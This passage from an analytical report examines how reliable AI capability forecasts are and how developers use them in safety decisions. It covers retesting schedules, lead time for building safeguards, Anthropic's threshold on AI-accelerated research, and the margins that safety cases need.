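Drift is a more serious problem for forecasts of future models. When training methods change, new errors no longer resemble old ones. If a forecaster had based an interval on errors from the years of seven-month doublings, faster growth would soon have pushed results outside it. Giving recent errors more weight helps, as does widening the interval after each miss, but neither correction takes effect until the first misses have happened. Zhang and colleagues accept the same limitation for their score limits. If a new kind of training let models achieve more with the same compute, too many new models would exceed the limit in the next period, and researchers would then refit it.

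#### A correction borrowed from finance

*The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), a self-published audit by an engineer who builds trading systems, proposes a way to widen intervals without waiting for outcomes. Saks starts from a familiar problem in finance, where someone who tries 40 worthless strategies will probably find one that looks good by luck. A forecaster who tries many versions of a model faces the same risk.

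The method estimates how many versions a forecaster might have tried and how good the best of them would look by chance. It then calculates the probability P that the forecast's apparent skill is more than luck. The first stage multiplies the interval's width by 1 + d, where d is 1 − P. Later stages can add allowances for overfitting and regulatory delay.

Saks applied this to a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which projected that AI would match AI researchers by about 2027. With an estimated 36 versions, P is 0.715 and d is 0.285. This makes an interval from 2025 to 2029 1.285 times as wide, extending it to early 2030. These figures follow correctly from the formulas, but Saks constructed the original interval from ranges in the essay, and Aschenbrenner had not published it himself.

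Saks preregistered a prediction that the first stage would widen the interval by a factor of at least 2.3. He reports that the prediction failed and blames his own overconfidence. But it could never have come true, because the first stage can at most double the interval's width. This limit holds because d is one minus a probability and so cannot exceed 1.

The inputs are a bigger problem. Saks uses the same assumed skill score of 2.5 and the same 12 years of data for every forecast, so P depends only on the estimated number of versions. Saks applies the largest correction to Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI might automate cognitive work, mainly because it lists about 70 parameters. A forecaster who disclosed less could receive a smaller correction.

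Saks also treats narrower ranges as if they were 95% intervals. For Davidson's model, he uses the range from the 25th to the 80th percentile, which covers 55% of the probability. If the distribution were normal, converting that range to a 95% interval would widen it by a factor of 2.6, whereas Saks's full correction only doubles it. For Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI, he uses the range from the 10th to the 80th percentile. The same conversion would widen that range by a factor of 1.8, compared with 1.5 for his correction.

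Saks acknowledges that the method has not been validated against outcomes. The backtests give a reason to doubt its first stage in particular, because that stage moves only the later end of an interval, and most of the large misses happened because models reached the capability earlier than forecast. The interval for the Cybench forecast began in April 2026, so the first stage would still have missed the model that passed 90% in February.

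## What safety decisions require of a capability forecast

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for railways and nuclear plants. For an AI model, the main claim might be that six months of public access will not give anyone serious help with a biological weapon. The developer would support that claim with narrower ones: the model failed the relevant tests, the testers drew out its best performance, the safeguards block most misuse, and nothing will overturn these findings before the next round of tests.

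The last claim is a forecast even though the model already exists, because better tools or more computation per answer can improve its performance long after release. Forecasts of stronger models matter when a developer decides how soon to test again, starts work on new safeguards or argues that its next model will stay below a dangerous level. In each case, the main danger is that the capability arrives earlier than forecast, but a much larger error is acceptable for some decisions than for others.

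### When to test again

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers should manage the gravest risks from the most advanced models on the European Union's market. In *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who led the drafting describe the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must run light tests throughout a model's life at "trigger points", which they can define by criteria such as time, training compute or stage of development. They must also update their safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, and sooner if they have reason to think their argument for safety no longer holds.

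Developers can schedule tests by progress instead of by the calendar. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. It also provided for risk forecasts, to give the company time to prepare safety measures. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Its early-warning tests were meant to leave a buffer before a model reached dangerous capabilities. Both companies have since revised these documents.

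A test triggered by growth in effective compute comes sooner when progress speeds up, without anyone having to revise a forecast. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes about ten months. If progress becomes twice as fast, it takes about five.

With a fixed testing schedule, the effect of a forecast error depends on how the developer uses the forecast. Suppose a developer tests its models every six months. In January its best model is below a danger threshold, and the developer forecasts that a model will cross it in October. A model crosses it in March, seven months earlier than forecast. The table shows how long the crossing would go unnoticed under four schedules, taking every date as the first of the month.

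| Tests after January | If the crossing comes in October, as forecast | If it comes in March |
|---|---|---|
| July and the next January | 3 months | 4 months |
| July, October and the next January | None | 4 months |
| October only | None | 7 months |
| April, July and October | None | 1 month |

The developer can safely use the forecast to add the October test, but not to drop the July test. Even if the forecast is worthless, regular tests limit the delay to six months on the original schedule and three months on the quarterly one. Testing every new model before anyone uses it would shorten the delay further, but it would not detect gains from new tools after release.

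The July test can give advance warning only if the crossing comes less than three months before the forecast date. That margin is small compared with past errors. Of the five milestones compared earlier, four arrived after a fifth to three fifths of the predicted wait. Applied to the nine-month forecast, those ratios would put the crossing between early March and mid-June, before the July test. The comparison is rough because those forecasts looked further ahead and milestones that have yet to arrive can't be scored.

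A single release can also cause much of such an error. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic appears to have made at least half a year's normal progress in the two months before Claude Mythos Preview. A threshold that the old trend put six months away would have arrived four months early.

### Preparing safeguards in time

Signatories of the Code define risk tiers, based mainly on capabilities, and describe the safeguards each tier would need. They must also estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and combined forecasts. Signatories must justify it and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. But this provision does not require them to attach a probability to the range, test the method on past models or compare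 the estimate with the outcome.

How much warning a developer needs depends on how long the safeguards take to build. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target date of 1 January 2027 and a completion date of 6 October 2026, so the work took about seven and a half months, three fewer than planned.

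If the developer in the example began similar work in January, it would finish in mid-August, six weeks before the forecast date but five and a half months after the actual crossing. If it waited for the July test, it would finish the following February, more than four months late even if the forecast had been exactly right.

Such a plan can absorb an error of at most the lead time minus the preparation time, which in this case is six weeks. To absorb an error of seven months, the developer would have to start more than 14 months before the forecast date. The regular review that signatories carry out under the Code covers expected development over only the next 12 months.

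If models reach the threshold later than forecast, the developer has paid for safeguards early, and they may still be useful. Holding back a model has greater drawbacks. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development. An exaggerated forecast could therefore also do harm by leading a careful developer to stop work.

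### Anthropic's threshold decision

Anthropic's policy contains a threshold that an expectation alone can trigger. One way to meet it is to have models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" that AI progress has doubled in speed, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Progress has doubled in speed if the company makes as much in one year as it would otherwise make in two.

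Decisions can be made earlier if they take expectations into account, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after developers have done the research behind it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the documents for Anthropic's share offering. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that such a delay had happened before.

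Whether progress on Anthropic's capability index has doubled in speed can depend on where the analysis places the break in the trend. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists a speed-up of 1.86 times with a break at Claude Opus 4.5, 2.00 at Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.28 at Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the speed-up to human research, so at that point it did not consider the condition about automation met either.

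By the summer, the estimates were very close to the threshold. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under 2 and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

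METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". METR's interval for the speed-up on the index was far too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

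On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. The next day, it disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because only the second took expected progress into account. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had already concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic was past the threshold.

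If the pace of progress had doubled by 15 July, the decision came almost four months late. At that pace, there would be about as much progress in those months as there was in eight months before. Deciding too early would probably have done less harm, since Anthropic's planned response consists mainly of security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development and further risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this response as a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in the company's safety roadmap.

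Outsiders cannot check the forecast behind the decision. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing evidence that included forecasts for future models. According to Zinner, Anthropic did not disclose which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

### Arguing that the next model will stay below a threshold

A forecast has to meet the highest standard when a developer uses it as evidence of safety. Under the Code, developers must include a safety margin whenever they judge a risk acceptable. The margin must reflect uncertainties such as later gains in capability and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Backtests can provide evidence of that accuracy, but under the Code developers choose the size of the margin. Developers must also list foreseeable conditions under which their argument would no longer hold, which could include a benchmark score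 above the top of the forecast range.

Suppose a developer in early 2025 had decided that a score of 80% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, would be dangerous. The high-elicitation forecast for January 2026 was 66%, which would have left a margin of 14 percentage points. The best model scored 82%, 16 points above the forecast. The margin has to be larger than the worst plausible underestimate at that lead time, and the 2021 forecast for MATH was 38 points too low. With a 38-point margin, even a threshold of 100% would rule out any forecast above 62%.

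A general capability index can also miss gains in the specific skill that a safety decision depends on. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses an unreleased Anthropic model called Model 2, which was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's index, or about one month of progress. But on a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understated Model 2 because Anthropic had not given it a wide range of general skills. An argument based on the index would have missed most of the gain in the ability to replace researchers, which is what the automation threshold concerns.

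The section on misalignment in Anthropic's August report covers only models that already existed, so it avoids forecasting the next one. Mowshowitz would have liked it to assess future models too. In its industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic accepts that at first, while the risk is merely plausible, an argument against sabotage by AI may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects developers to add other evidence, such as monitoring and signs that their models are not inclined to deceive.

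### How much weight an untested forecast deserves

Planning with an imperfect forecast is reasonable because every plan relies on one. A developer that makes no forecast and prepares no new safeguards is acting as if capabilities will stay the same. For all five milestones compared earlier, that assumption was less accurate than the forecast. A developer can also revise its plans after each test and begin with safeguards that would be useful whenever models reach the threshold.

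The argument against relying on an untested forecast interval when deciding whether to deploy a model is that a safety case needs evidence for each claim. An interval with no track record shows only how confident its author is, and that author may be the company that wants to release the model.

The hidden risk can be large. Suppose a developer approves another six months of use whenever its 95% interval for the crossing date begins after the next test. If the interval is calibrated and misses equally often on either side, the chance of a crossing before the next test is at most 2.5% per decision. Over six independent decisions in three years, the chance of at least one such crossing is at most 14%. If the interval covers only 80% of outcomes, these limits rise to 10% and 47%. No forecaster of frontier models has enough independent outcomes to tell 80% coverage from 95%.

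A developer cannot test a model that does not exist, so giving such an interval no weight may seem too strict. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because they apply to different decisions. A planner can correct an error at the next test, but a deployment argument has to hold until then. The developer can test a finished model directly before releasing it, so it needs a forecast only for later improvements and for more capable versions that its staff may use before the next full test.

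When a forecast's uncertainty interval has not been tested, a developer can instead use the largest error in its own record, though later errors may be larger if that record is short. If its past forecasts have been up to seven months too late, a threshold forecast to be nine months away could be reached in two months, which justifies waiting only that long before the next test.
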